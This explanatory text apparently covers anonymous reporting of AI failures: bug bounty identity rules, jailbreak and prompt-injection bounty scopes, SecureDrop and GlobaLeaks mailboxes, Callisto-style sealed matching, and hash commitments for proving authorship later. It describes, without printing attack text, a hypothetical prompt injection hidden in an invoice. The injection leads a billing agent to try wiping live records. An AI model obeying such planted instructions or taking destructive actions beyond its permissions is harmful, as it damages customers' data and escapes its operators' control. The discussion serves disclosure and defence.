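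Hoefer adds that a candid incident report is useful to people trying to prevent the next incident, but may be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to show what a company knew. A company that expects its internal records to leak may write less down, which would leave later engineers with less information.

These reasons are much stronger against publication than against a confidential report to an authority. Federal law makes a similar distinction. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the engineer suspected a violation, she could therefore send details from the log to New York's Attorney General at less legal risk than to a public database, but other developers would not see her account.

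## Bug bounties and credit for vulnerability finders

Outsiders who find a vulnerability have little use for employee channels and more often turn to a bug bounty, in which a company pays people for reporting flaws in its products. Bounties have long let researchers get paid while building a reputation under a pen name, called a handle. That became harder in 2026, largely because AI tools began producing reports faster than companies could read them.

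### From submission to payment

Suppose an outside researcher with the handle "nightjar" finds a way to trigger the deletion in the engineer's story. She hides an instruction in an invoice, and the billing agent follows it and tries to wipe the live records of a test account she set up. The agent's developer runs a bug bounty programme on HackerOne, a platform that receives reports for many companies.

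Nightjar has to prove her identity before she can report anything to a paid programme on HackerOne. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) says HackerOne introduced this rule between July and September 2026. Before that, a researcher could submit under a handle and prove her identity only if she was due a reward. Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions* describes the check, which the company Veriff carries out. Nightjar needs a physical document such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. She may fail the check if she uses a VPN or another tool that hides her network address. She must repeat it every year.

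A developer can also link her tests to her handle. Anthropic's bounty terms of May 2026, for example, require researchers to open test accounts with a HackerOne email address and to put their handle in every request. A developer with such a rule can identify everything nightjar tried, including failed attempts.

HackerOne then sorts the reports, a step called triage. Lee writes that software agents now process close to half of them, closing clear spam and duplicates, and that a person looks again if the researcher comments on a closed report. HackerOne's staff try to confirm the rest. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the software company's guide for its security team, says the team usually trusts HackerOne's verdict and doesn't always repeat the check.

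Anthropic then checks for duplicates. It pays only for the first report that lets it fully reproduce the problem. If someone else sent a complete report an hour before nightjar, she gets nothing, even though she did the same work. If the earlier report was too vague to reproduce the problem, she can still be paid.

While the developer works on a fix, it can question the researcher through her HackerOne account. Anthropic's terms also let the company share a report's details with third parties as needed to address the flaw. HackerOne then pays the researcher, and the person who passed the identity check must be the one named on the tax documents, so a friend can't stand in for her. Anthropic promises to keep her name and contact details private unless she consents or the law requires disclosure, and to credit her publicly only with her permission.

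| Stage | Who sees the handle | Who can connect it with her legal name |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | HackerOne | HackerOne and Veriff |
| Testing | The developer | HackerOne and Veriff |
| Triage, duplicate check and fix | HackerOne and the developer | HackerOne and Veriff |
| Payment | HackerOne | HackerOne and Veriff, and possibly a tax office |
| Public credit | Everyone, if she agrees | No one new, unless she chooses to use her real name |

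The developer and the public know nightjar only by her pseudonym, while HackerOne knows her name and keeps it confidential. The developer never needs her name, but a court could seek it from HackerOne, which would have it even if her report had earned nothing.

### Platforms, brokers and coordinators

Nightjar could instead sell her report to a broker. The best known is the Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro. It buys vulnerability reports, passes them to the companies that make the software, and publishes an advisory about each flaw. The finder can appear in the advisory under a real name, a handle or "anonymous". The software company deals with the broker, so it doesn't have to know who found the flaw, but the broker has to know whom it is paying.

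CERT/CC accepts anonymous reports and pays nothing, so reporters have no tax form to fill in. But Longpre and colleagues counted 13 compulsory fields on its report form, compared with five on Anthropic's and four on the Bugcrowd form for OpenAI's security bounty.

| Route | Does it pay? | Who learns the legal name? | Who could later confirm who found the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform (HackerOne) | Yes, in bounty programmes | The platform | The platform, or the finder by using her account |
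| Broker (Zero Day Initiative) | Yes | The broker | The broker |
| Coordinator (CERT/CC) | No | Nobody, if the reporter leaves it out | Nobody, unless the reporter kept some proof |

A broker suits someone who fears the software company but trusts a third party. Her position is like that of an SEC tipster with a lawyer, except that the broker pays her directly and doesn't owe her a lawyer's duty of secrecy. CERT/CC is the safest of these routes for someone who trusts nobody with her name, but it is the worst for anyone who wants credit later.

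### Where the credit appears

Most software vulnerabilities that become public get a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a shared catalogue. A CVE record can include credits. Each credit is free text, so it can hold a legal name, a handle or "anonymous", and it can carry a label such as finder, reporter, coordinator or tool. With these labels, a record can separately credit the person who found a flaw and the person who reported it. This solves a problem with the AI Incident Database's leaderboard, which credits whoever submits a report.

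Many companies also thank researchers on an acknowledgements page or in the notes to a software update. Bug bounty platforms give each researcher a reputation score, which rises when companies accept their reports and falls when companies reject them. The score is more useful to a working researcher than any single credit because companies use it to decide whom to invite to private programmes.

The organisation that published a CVE record can edit it years later to replace "anonymous" with a name, but it has to decide whose name to use. A broker can look up whom it paid, and a platform can see which account sent the report. If the report reached CERT/CC with no name or contact address, a person who claims it later is in the same position as the engineer who was one of three people claiming the same text. The claimant would need their own proof, such as a hash of a secret message, with the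 hash published before anyone else knew of the flaw.

The CVE list also keeps earlier versions of its records, so anyone can see that a finder was first listed as anonymous and when the name was added. A former employer who had stopped looking for the source might notice.

A researcher credited under a handle can claim her credit later without any change to the record. If her handle is Nightjar, for example, she can post a message from that account saying who she is, and every credit earned under the handle becomes hers. She can't claim them one at a time, so if one of her reports embarrassed a company that might sue her, claiming the others also reveals that she wrote that one. She could have used a separate handle for the risky report, but that handle would have started with no reputation.

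### Why payers want a name

Bounty programs have several reasons to identify the people they pay. HackerOne says it checks identities for payments because of financial and regulatory obligations. Anthropic's terms exclude anyone who is on a sanctions list or lives in a country under US government sanctions. Some companies refuse to pay their own staff, who might otherwise sell them flaws they already knew about or had even introduced themselves.

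HackenProof's *Hinkal Bug Bounty* combines several such conditions. Hinkal makes software for payments that hide the sender, the recipient and the amount, yet its bounty requires an identity check. It excludes current and former employees of the company and its contractors. The finder must be the first to report the flaw, must do so within 24 hours of discovering it and can't publish anything without Hinkal's consent. If the engineer's company used the same terms, she would be ineligible as an employee. Waiting until she left wouldn't help, because former employees are also excluded and she would have missed the deadline.

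People who build and test cryptocurrency software have argued about identity checks more than most, because many of them work under pseudonyms. In 2023 LayerZero, whose software passes messages between blockchains, launched a $15 million bounty programme, the largest in the industry until then, and required finders to identify themselves to be paid. DL News' *LayerZero demands anonymous devs reveal identities to work on new bug bounty* reports arguments from both sides, though none from LayerZero.

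An anonymous developer defended the checks, saying that team members at some projects had submitted bugs they already knew about and collected the reward. Without checks, the developer said, a project might also pay North Korean hackers posing as honest researchers. Others in the industry added that tax and money-laundering rules leave projects little choice.

Oliver Hörr of Hats Finance, which runs a rival bounty system with no central operator, called the checks unjust to anonymous developers and risky for the researchers who protect the industry. He thought dishonest team members could do more harm in other ways than by manipulating bounties. Alphasoup, a pseudonymous code auditor, asked what an honest researcher in a place under sanctions, such as Cuba, was supposed to do with a discovery.

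Hörr has a point about staff, because an identity check stops an employee who claims a bounty in her own name but not one who asks a friend to send the report and shares the money. His argument is much weaker against the sanctions rules, which a company must follow whether or not it thinks they make its software safer. Alphasoup's researcher could still report the flaw without payment through a channel that didn't ask for her name, if one existed, but she might be tempted to sell it to someone else. Alphasoup also said that every substantial bounty it had received had required its identity in some way, which suggests that LayerZero was making an existing practice more explicit. Some in the industry hoped for zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that a finder is eligible without revealing who she is.

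### What the AI programmes accept

AI companies usually separate security flaws from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Nightjar's hidden instruction belongs to a third category, prompt injection, in which an outsider's text takes control of someone else's agent. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March that excludes jailbreaks but accepts prompt injections if, in at least half of attempts, they make an OpenAI agent do something harmful or leak a user's sensitive information.

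Google's bounty for its AI products excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. However, Longpre and colleagues studied Google's rules in mid-2025 and found that three of its four categories of prompt attack were in scope. Someone who found nightjar's flaw would have to read the current rules closely to know whether Google might pay. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the top reward at $30,000. Google had by then paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products.

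Anthropic's main bounty covers its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but gives an email address for reporting them. Because a reporter can use a throwaway email account, they can report a jailbreak more anonymously than a software flaw.

| Programme | What it accepts | Publication | Anonymous reports in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws and, since March 2026, harmful actions by its agents | Possible for security flaws | No |
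| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | After Anthropic confirms in writing | Yes |
| Google | Security and abuse flaws in its AI products | Possible | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any developer's AI | Possible | No |

Anthropic's "yes" is now doubtful. In May 2026 the company closed its unpaid reporting programme on HackerOne and directed reporters to its paid one (Anthropic, 2026). HackerOne's identity rule, which followed within months, exempts unpaid programmes but not paid ones. Anthropic also offers a direct submission form, but it is unclear whether the rule covers people who use it. If it does, none of these four programmes would accept an anonymous report of a software flaw.

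The largest bounties are for jailbreaks, but the programmes that offer them have stricter conditions for finders. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many topics, against a system it had not yet released. In April 2026, OpenAI offered the same amount for a single prompt that made GPT-5.5 answer five questions about biological dangers, and in July it doubled the amount and extended the programme to later models (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a winner could be paid but still be unable to show a future employer what she had found.

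### Who found a jailbreak first

OpenAI's April terms offered the full $25,000 for the "first true universal jailbreak" that cleared all five questions. Anyone else could receive only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion. Anthropic's rule for its main bounty is similar, and Google (2023) ruled out rewards for issues it already knew about.

These rules work well when two reports describe the same line of faulty code. They are harder to apply to jailbreaks, because prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness, and nearly identical ones may succeed for different reasons. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, which is sensible, but only the developer can investigate the cause. In May 2026 the company warned that it was already working on a broad fix for ways around the permission prompts in its coding tool, Claude Code, and would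 probably close new reports about them as duplicates, so finders have to take its word that it already knew about the flaws they report.

The company needs to know only when each report arrived and enough detail to compare the reports; it doesn't need the finder's name for any of this. An anonymous finder is at a disadvantage if she wants to contest the result, because she may have no account from which to do so.

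Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, along with a HackerOne programme for reporting those found in its model Claude Fable 5. The scale adds up four scores: how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. A public jailbreak gets the top score on the last measure, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. The same jailbreak may therefore rate as more severe if its finder publishes it, which makes sense as a measure of danger. Anthropic's draft does not mention reward amounts, but a company that set rewards by such a scale would pay finders less for keeping a jailbreak confidential.

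### Machine-written reports

The maintainers of curl, a free program that many other programs use to transfer data, were among the first to complain about AI-written reports. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning plausible text about flaws that didn't exist. Only about 5% of submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. He tried requiring reporters to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned person could open a new account the next day. Curl shut down its bounty on 1 February 2026.

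Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all written with AI help, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 curl had received about two reports a week, 5% of which described real vulnerabilities, so it learned of one about every ten weeks. At the new rates it would learn of one roughly every 12 days. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects told him they saw the same trend.

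Other programmes still had to deal with a great deal of rubbish:

- HackerOne stopped taking submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, as Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reported in April.
- GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.
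- Apple capped open reports after AI findings that nobody had checked filled its queue, according to Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*. The flood had hidden a genuine $200,000 flaw in macOS, as Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, put it.
- Google suspended its bounty for open-source software on 1 October, until 2027. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, quotes its explanation that automated submissions had risen sharply, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google's other bounties stayed open.

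Google's complaint came about five months after Stenberg's good news. Better AI tools can't explain the difference, since reporters to both projects had access to them. Money may be part of the explanation, because curl had ended its bounty while Google was offering between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, enough to tempt someone to run a tool on every project and submit whatever it produced.

HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Lee writes that the proportion of useful reports is improving and that in October the company validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. These are HackerOne's own figures, and they don't show how much the identity check contributed, because the company changed several things at once.

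The check addresses the weakness that Stenberg found in bans, because someone with one passport can't easily open a new account every day. HackerOne also uses a researcher's record to distinguish what Lee calls a "highly experienced, trusted researcher" from a new account that relies entirely on automated tools. Companies can also set their own thresholds, such as the 150 reputation points that Hinkal requires to submit a report.

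These filters disadvantage first-time anonymous reporters. Such a reporter has no record, so she looks like someone who has opened an account to submit machine-written reports in bulk. To earn a reputation she would have to file other reports, which an insider with one important thing to say has no reason to do. Even an experienced researcher loses her standing if she opens a new account to protect herself. Cryptographers have proposed ways to carry a good record over to a new pseudonym, but these bounties don't use them.

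A company can instead judge the report. GitHub's *Raising the bar* welcomes newcomers and asks them to bring a working proof of concept, a demonstration that anyone on the security team can repeat. Nightjar can provide one by attaching her invoice. The engineer can't, because what she saw depended on one customer's settings and a password that expired that afternoon, and she couldn't reasonably repeat the deletion to prove it. Hinkal also charges $5 per submission, which costs an honest reporter very little but would cost someone with 10,000 machine-written reports $50,000. However, most ways of paying reveal who paid.

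### Legal safe harbour

Researchers who test a system without permission may break anti-hacking laws. *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools* points out that most of these laws predate the idea of hacking for good. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would stop charging people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For instance, someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice may not be looking for a security flaw.

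HackerOne published a voluntary safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers, and to support them if somebody else brings a claim over research the company authorised. These companies can display a banner on their HackerOne profile to show they have joined. Anthropic makes its own promise in its bounty terms, but it alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Researchers must also follow the rest of the policy, which bans them from telling anyone about a flaw until Anthropic gives written permission.

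Anthropic's safe harbour does not explicitly require a legal name. Its conditions are mostly about conduct, such as not copying data or disrupting the service. A researcher who uses a handle can benefit from it fairly easily, because the handle is in every request she sent, so the company can match the odd traffic in its logs to the person who then reported a flaw.

A lasting pseudonym offers outside researchers better legal protection than complete anonymity. If a tester gives no name or pseudonym, her tests look like an attack. If the company traces them to her, she has to show that she sent the anonymous report that arrived that week, and she may not be able to without a receipt. She would also have trouble getting a company to support her against a third party's lawsuit, because it wouldn't know who she was.

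These promises do not cover the engineer. She read the log as part of her job and did no testing, so her legal risk comes from her confidentiality agreement, which a promise to tolerate testing does not waive.

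## Anonymous mailboxes and sealed reports: SecureDrop, GlobaLeaks and Callisto

Many newsrooms run anonymous mailboxes for sources, much like the portal that New York's Attorney General launched in 2019. The newsroom leaves its questions in the mailbox and waits for the source to log back in with her code. It can't contact her any other way, so if she never returns, the questions go unanswered.

### SecureDrop, step by step

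Investigators can often identify a journalist's source without the journalist's help. *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025), a talk on mailbox software for newsrooms, points out that they can get call logs from the phone company and similar records from the email provider. The software's manual, SecureDrop (2025), gives two American examples. The government obtained records for 20 Associated Press phone lines and a warrant for the Gmail account of James Rosen, a Fox News reporter, without telling the AP or Rosen. Prosecutors charged the alleged sources in both cases, although the journalists had not named anyone.

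SecureDrop is free software that an organisation runs on two servers in its own building, so no phone or email company holds records. Aaron Swartz developed the first version in 2012, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit, has maintained it since October 2013. The recommended equipment costs between $2,200 and $2,400, according to SecureDrop (2026), but staff need training and someone has to maintain the servers.

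Suppose the invented AI incident database had installed SecureDrop. Under the instructions in that manual and in SecureDrop's *How To Submit*, the engineer would do the following:

1. She takes a computer her employer doesn't own to a busy café she doesn't normally visit. For very sensitive disclosures, SecureDrop's developers suggest buying a new one with cash. They also warn against using a home internet connection.
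2. She opens Tor Browser, which hides her network address. An ordinary browser can't open a SecureDrop site. She checks the site's address against the Foundation's public directory, in case someone has set up a fake.
3. The site shows her a codename, a string of random words, which she memorises. She can't choose her own, since people might pick one that gives them away.
4. She describes what the log showed and sends the message. The server encrypts it on arrival, and only the staff can decrypt it.
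5. A staff member reads the message under a two-word pseudonym, which is different from her codename. He asks whether the agent had permission to delete records.
6. A few days later she returns through Tor, enters her codename, reads the question and answers it. She deletes his message before leaving.

The server doesn't record the engineer's network address or browser type, only the date and time of her newest message. A court could still order the release of what the database holds, but the order would have to go to the database's operator, who could contest it. SecureDrop doesn't support sharing one installation among several organisations, because whoever ran it could receive a secret order that the others never heard about. To send her FLARE-AI report to all ten recipients this way, the engineer would need ten mailboxes and ten codenames.

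SecureDrop still leaves the source with some risks. Its developers tell sources to turn off JavaScript, so her browser can't encrypt the message, and the server briefly handles it in readable form. An intruder who controlled the server could therefore read new messages as they arrived, though not old ones. Anyone monitoring her connection can also see that she is using Tor, and network logs may reveal this later. If she used it at the office, she might be the only person there who did so that week. SecureDrop's threat model also assumes that her computer is free of malware and that the organisation receiving the report wants to protect her.

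### The GlobaLeaks receipt

GlobaLeaks, another free mailbox system, gives the reporter a random 16-digit number after she submits her report. GlobaLeaks' *Application security* explains that the number is meant to look like a phone number, so she can hide it among her contacts. She can use Tor or an ordinary browser. An ordinary browser is easier but protects her less, although its history shows only a visit to the home page because GlobaLeaks keeps the page address the same while she works.

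The reporter can also decide whether and when to tell the recipient who she is, according to GlobaLeaks' *User Features*. This is close to what the engineer wants. She could report anonymously in March and add her name the following year, and the recipient would know the name came from someone holding the original receipt. But the disclosure is confidential, so she would still have to ask the recipient to vouch for her to anyone else.

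### How hard is a code to guess?

A codename of *w* words, each drawn at random from a list of *L* words, has *L*^*w* possible values. SecureDrop's English list is based on one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, for Diceware, a method of choosing passwords by rolling dice. A standard Diceware list has 7,776 words, one for each outcome of five rolls. A seven-word codename from such a list would have 7,776⁷ possible values, or about 1.7 × 10²⁷, and a guesser would have to try half of them on average.

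| Code | Possible values | Average time at a million guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| Four words | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 58 years |
| 16 digits | 10¹⁶ | 158 years |
| Seven words | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 27 trillion years |

An attacker could make a million guesses a second only by copying the database and guessing on their own machines. The website would slow them down too much. GlobaLeaks, for example, makes a visitor wait up to 60 seconds after repeated failures. Even with a copy of the database, the attacker would need a great deal of hardware, because GlobaLeaks protects receipts with a deliberately slow function that needs 128 MB of memory for each guess.

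But the 16-digit receipt is weaker when a site holds many reports. Software normally mixes a different random value, called a salt, into each user's password before storing it, so a thief has to attack each user separately. GlobaLeaks uses one salt for all the reporters on a system, probably because they have no usernames for looking up separate salts. A thief can therefore test each guess against every report at once. With 1,000 reports in the database, the first success would come after about 10¹³ guesses, or just under four months at a million guesses a second. It would open one of the reports, but not necessarily the engineer's. A large AI company has enough computing power to do this, though few other attackers do.

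### Lost, stolen and shared codes

The engineer is much more likely to lose her code than to have someone guess it. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Case handling and communication* warns users of its whistleblower portal that if they lose their 16-digit code, staff can no longer communicate with them and may have to drop the case. The ministry can't send a replacement to someone whose address it doesn't have. The engineer could file a second report, but she couldn't show that the first was also hers.

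SecureDrop's developers advise sources to memorise the codename and then destroy any written copy. This is good advice for a conversation that lasts a few weeks, but riskier for a source who wants credit a year later, because seven random words are easy to forget if she doesn't use them. She could log in every month to refresh her memory, but each visit is another chance for someone to notice her using Tor.

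Software faults can also lock a reporter out. ISGroup (2026) tested GlobaLeaks' security and reported a medium-severity finding titled "Submission blocks existing receipt access".

Anyone who steals a reporter's SecureDrop codename can read any replies she hasn't deleted and send messages as her. A stolen GlobaLeaks receipt gives access to the report itself. If her manager finds either code in her desk and works out which site it belongs to, he can log in and learn that she has been writing to the database.

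She might also share the code deliberately, for instance with a colleague who helped write the report. Both could then answer questions, but the database's staff couldn't tell which of them was writing, and either could later claim to be the sole author.

### Using a codename to claim credit

A codename shows continuity. The person who logs in today knows the same secret as the person who sent the report, so they are probably the same person. It doesn't establish who that person is, and it could support the engineer's claim to authorship only under certain conditions:

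- The database has kept her account.
- Its staff can still tell which published report came from that account.
- Nobody else has ever had the codename.
- The staff are honest and willing to confirm what they know.

The first condition may well fail, because SecureDrop's developers encourage organisations to delete material from the server regularly. If staff delete a conversation but leave the account open, the source's codename still works. If they delete the account, everything the server holds about her is destroyed and she can't log in again. Deletion protects her from a thief or a court, but it removes the evidence for her claim. Database operators who wanted to allow later credit could delete her messages but keep the account, with a note of which report came from it.

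The server also deletes the date of a source's previous message when the source sends a new one. If the engineer came back after a year and posted "I wrote this", the server would hold only the date of that claim. To show when her original report arrived, she would need the database to have recorded that date separately.

Suppose all the conditions hold and she wants to convince a prospective employer that she wrote the report. The employer could give her a random phrase to post in her mailbox, then ask the database's operators whether the report's author had posted it. This would show the employer that she controls the account, and the operators needn't learn her name. Giving the employer her codename instead would let the employer impersonate her. But checking the phrase would work only if the database still existed and its operators were honest. To avoid depending on them, she would have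 to prepare a cryptographic proof of authorship before sending the report.

### A hotline for AI agents

In September 2026, Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* reported that two new hotlines let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. The AI Contact Hotline, which dates from the same month, lets agents write to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. His published work includes METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face.

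The hotline is a very simple anonymous mailbox. Each conversation has its own link, and anyone who has the link can read the messages and add more. The link serves as a codename, but it is harder to keep secret because an agent can't memorise it and has to save it somewhere to return in a later session. The company running the agent can usually read whatever the agent saves, as well as the record of the session in which it wrote the report. An employee who found the link there could open the conversation and reply as the agent.

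Greenblatt can tell that two messages came through the same link, but not whether the same agent wrote both, or whether an AI wrote either. He asks people not to use the hotline. He also publishes cryptographic keys in several places so that agents can check that they are writing to him, and tells them not to trust the keys if the copies differ. SecureDrop's directory of addresses also helps people avoid fake mailboxes, which are an easy way to catch those who want to report something.

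### Anonymous reports to company hotlines

Ordinary company hotlines receive far more reports than these specialised systems. Anonymous reporting through company hotlines has risen or stayed high in recent years, reversing an earlier move towards named reports, according to *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore* (Keating, 2026). Gregory Keating, a lawyer at the employment firm Littler, cites data from NAVEX, which sells hotline services to companies. The data cover more than 2 million reports from over 4,000 organisations.

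Keating attributes the trend to job insecurity, general instability and fear of retaliation. That is plausible, but people might also report anonymously more often because web forms make it easier, and a count of reports can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

For an AI mailbox, it would be more useful to know how many anonymous reporters return to answer questions than to compare how often investigators substantiate anonymous and named reports. An investigator who gets no answer may have to close a case as unproven even if the report was true, so a lower rate for anonymous reports could reflect lost contact as much as poor information.

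### Callisto's sealed reports

With a mailbox, the recipient reads the report straight away. Some people don't want anyone to read their report unless somebody else has made the same complaint, because they fear being the only accuser. In 2012 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed that a third party hold an allegation in escrow and release it only when another person made a matching one.

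Callisto, an American non-profit, built such a system for students who had experienced sexual assault. Anjana Rajan and colleagues published its matching protocol in 2018. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. A student enters something that identifies the offender uniquely, such as the address of his social-media profile.
2. Her device disguises the identifier and sends it to a key server. The server processes it with a secret key and sends it back. Her device removes the disguise and is left with a random-looking value. Anyone who enters the same identifier gets the same value, but the key server never sees the identifier.
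3. From this value, her device works out a tag and a straight line. The height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is the encryption key.
4. Her device encrypts her entry with the key. It uploads the encrypted entry, the tag and a single point on the line. Each student's point is at a different place on the line.
5. If a second student names the same offender, her entry has the same tag, and her point is on the same line. Two points determine a line, so the system can now calculate the key and a counsellor can open both entries.

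For example, if the line is *y* = 3*x* + 7, the key is 7. The first student's point is (2, 13). Lines through that point can cross the vertical axis at any height, so that point alone gives no information about the key. With the second student's point, (5, 22), the slope is (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, and the key is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. The real system uses very large numbers and arithmetic in which results wrap around.

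The key server in step 2 prevents the guessing attack on hashed email addresses described earlier. Anyone who obtained the database would have to send each guess to the server, which can limit how many it answers. Because anyone who enters the offender's identifier can work out the key, Callisto also adds a layer of encryption that only the counsellor can remove.

When there is a match, the counsellor contacts the students separately and explains their options. Each can still decide to do nothing.

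### Higher thresholds and false reports

Later designs can wait for more than two reports. The geometry extends easily to higher thresholds, because three points determine a parabola and four determine a cubic curve. *Cryptography for #MeToo*, by Benjamin Kuykendall, Hugo Krawczyk and Tal Rabin (2019), divides the work among several authorities and keeps the accusations hidden until they reach a set number. Venkat Arun and colleagues (2020) let each accuser choose her own threshold, so a cautious person can wait for four others while someone else waits for only one.

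An offender could find out whether anyone has filed a sealed report against him by filing a false one that names himself. If the system then announced a match, he would know that somebody had accused him, and he might guess who. With a threshold of *t* reports, he needs *t* − 1 false ones to detect a single honest accuser, or just one if the threshold is two, so a higher threshold helps only if it is hard to open several accounts.

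Callisto made the attack harder by requiring a university email address and putting a counsellor between the match and the people involved. But checking who opens an account means collecting some information about them, and a system that collected none would be easy to probe.

### A match key for AI failures

If the database let people seal reports about AI failures until a matching one arrived, it would need an equivalent of the offender's profile address. The combination of the model, its version and the type of failure could serve this purpose. The engineer would enter the billing agent's model, the version number and "attempted destructive action". If an employee at another company had reported the same version for trying to wipe a file server, the two reports would match and reveal a recurring flaw that neither company had disclosed.

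Two reports match only if both people enter exactly the same thing. A profile address has one correct form, but one reporter might describe a failure as "data loss" and the other as "acting without permission". A fixed list of failure types would help, but reporters could still choose differently. Suppose each reporter independently picks the right type 80% of the time and the right version 90% of the time, and their mistakes never coincide. Both reports would then be fully correct in (0.8 × 0.9)² of cases, or about 52%, so the system would miss nearly half the true matches.

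Model versions are especially hard to match because a developer may update a model without changing its public name, and someone using an agent often can't tell which model it runs on. If the database left out the version, reports about a popular model would match almost at once, so sealing them would achieve very little.

There would also be so few keys that someone could try them all. With 20 models, five versions of each and 30 types of failure, there are only 3,000. A developer could file a false report under every key for its own models and wait to see which ones matched. Even the engineer's manager could file one false report about the billing agent. A match would suggest to him that one of the five people who opened the log had reported it.

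Matching reports can also describe a single failure, for example when two colleagues saw the same log. The match would corroborate the engineer's account, but it wouldn't show that the flaw affects other customers.

The most serious objection is that a sealed report warns nobody until it is opened. If the engineer's report had waited a year for a match, several developers would have left their agents' access to live data unchanged in the meantime. That delay would be hard to justify for a dangerous flaw, even to protect her.

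Her complaint about the manager is a better fit. He has a name and a work email address, so a match key is easy to construct, and another employee whose ticket he closed would enter the same one. She could send her account of the agent through an anonymous mailbox immediately and seal the accusation that he hid the event from the customer. She would have to write the two reports so that nobody could connect them, which may be difficult because both concern the same night.

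Psst, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, similarly lets workers put what they know into an encrypted "digital safe" and wait to see whether others have the same concern. Psst's lawyers help connect related accounts. A lawyer can recognise that "data loss" and "acting without permission" describe the same problem, which an exact match key can't do. But the lawyer has to read both accounts first, so workers who want this kind of matching have to trust Psst with what they wrote. Callisto's protocol keeps an entry sealed from everyone until a second person names the same offender.

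## Proving authorship later with commitments and ring signatures

A mailbox code helps the engineer prove authorship only while the mailbox's operators can still vouch for her. If she prepares before sending the report, she can make a proof that anyone can check without them.

She needs the one-way hash function described earlier and a digital signature. Finding two texts with the same hash is practically impossible, so publishing a hash commits her to one text. The author makes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

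### A sealed claim

Before sending the report, the engineer computes

*c* = H(report, her public key, a random number)

where H is the hash function. The value *c* is a commitment, a short value that she publishes now and that fixes a hidden message she can reveal later. She then does the following:

1. She sends *c* to a time-stamping service, which adds the date and signs the result. The service never sees the report.
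2. She adds *c* as the last line of her report and sends it to the database.
3. She keeps the original text, the random number and her secret key as her receipt.
4. A year later she reveals the text, her public key and the random number. Anyone can put them through H and check that the result is *c*.
5. She uses her secret key to sign a phrase that the prospective employer has just made up, which shows that the public key is hers.

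She has to keep the original text because the database's editors may change the published version. If they correct a comma or remove the customer's name, it will no longer give the same hash.

Without the random number, *c* would expose her, because her key would be the only missing input once the report is public. If the company has 2,000 employees and a list of their public keys, her manager could compute all 2,000 hashes in well under a second and see which one matches *c*. With a 128-bit random number, he would have up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ values to try for each employee, which could take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion guesses a second.

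The hash *c* must also cover her public key. Otherwise, once she revealed the report and the random number, the first person to see them could present them as his own. With her key included, he would also need her secret key for step 5, and he can't substitute his own key because that would change the hash.

A rival could still take the published report, combine it with his own key and make a new commitment. Only the date would show that his came later, so the date must come from someone other than the claimant. Anthropic publishes a ledger of commitments to vulnerabilities that its models have found in open-source software. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, each entry is the hash of a record that includes a description of the flaw and steps to reproduce it. Anthropic releases the record later, and anyone can then check it against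 the hash. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own files and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. An outsider can confirm that a record hasn't changed since its hash appeared on the page, but has to trust Anthropic about anything before that.

The ledger also keeps withdrawn commitments visible, which makes it harder to cheat by committing to a thousand guesses and revealing only the correct one. An anonymous reporter could do the same without anyone noticing the other 999, although a report as detailed as the engineer's would be very hard to guess in advance.

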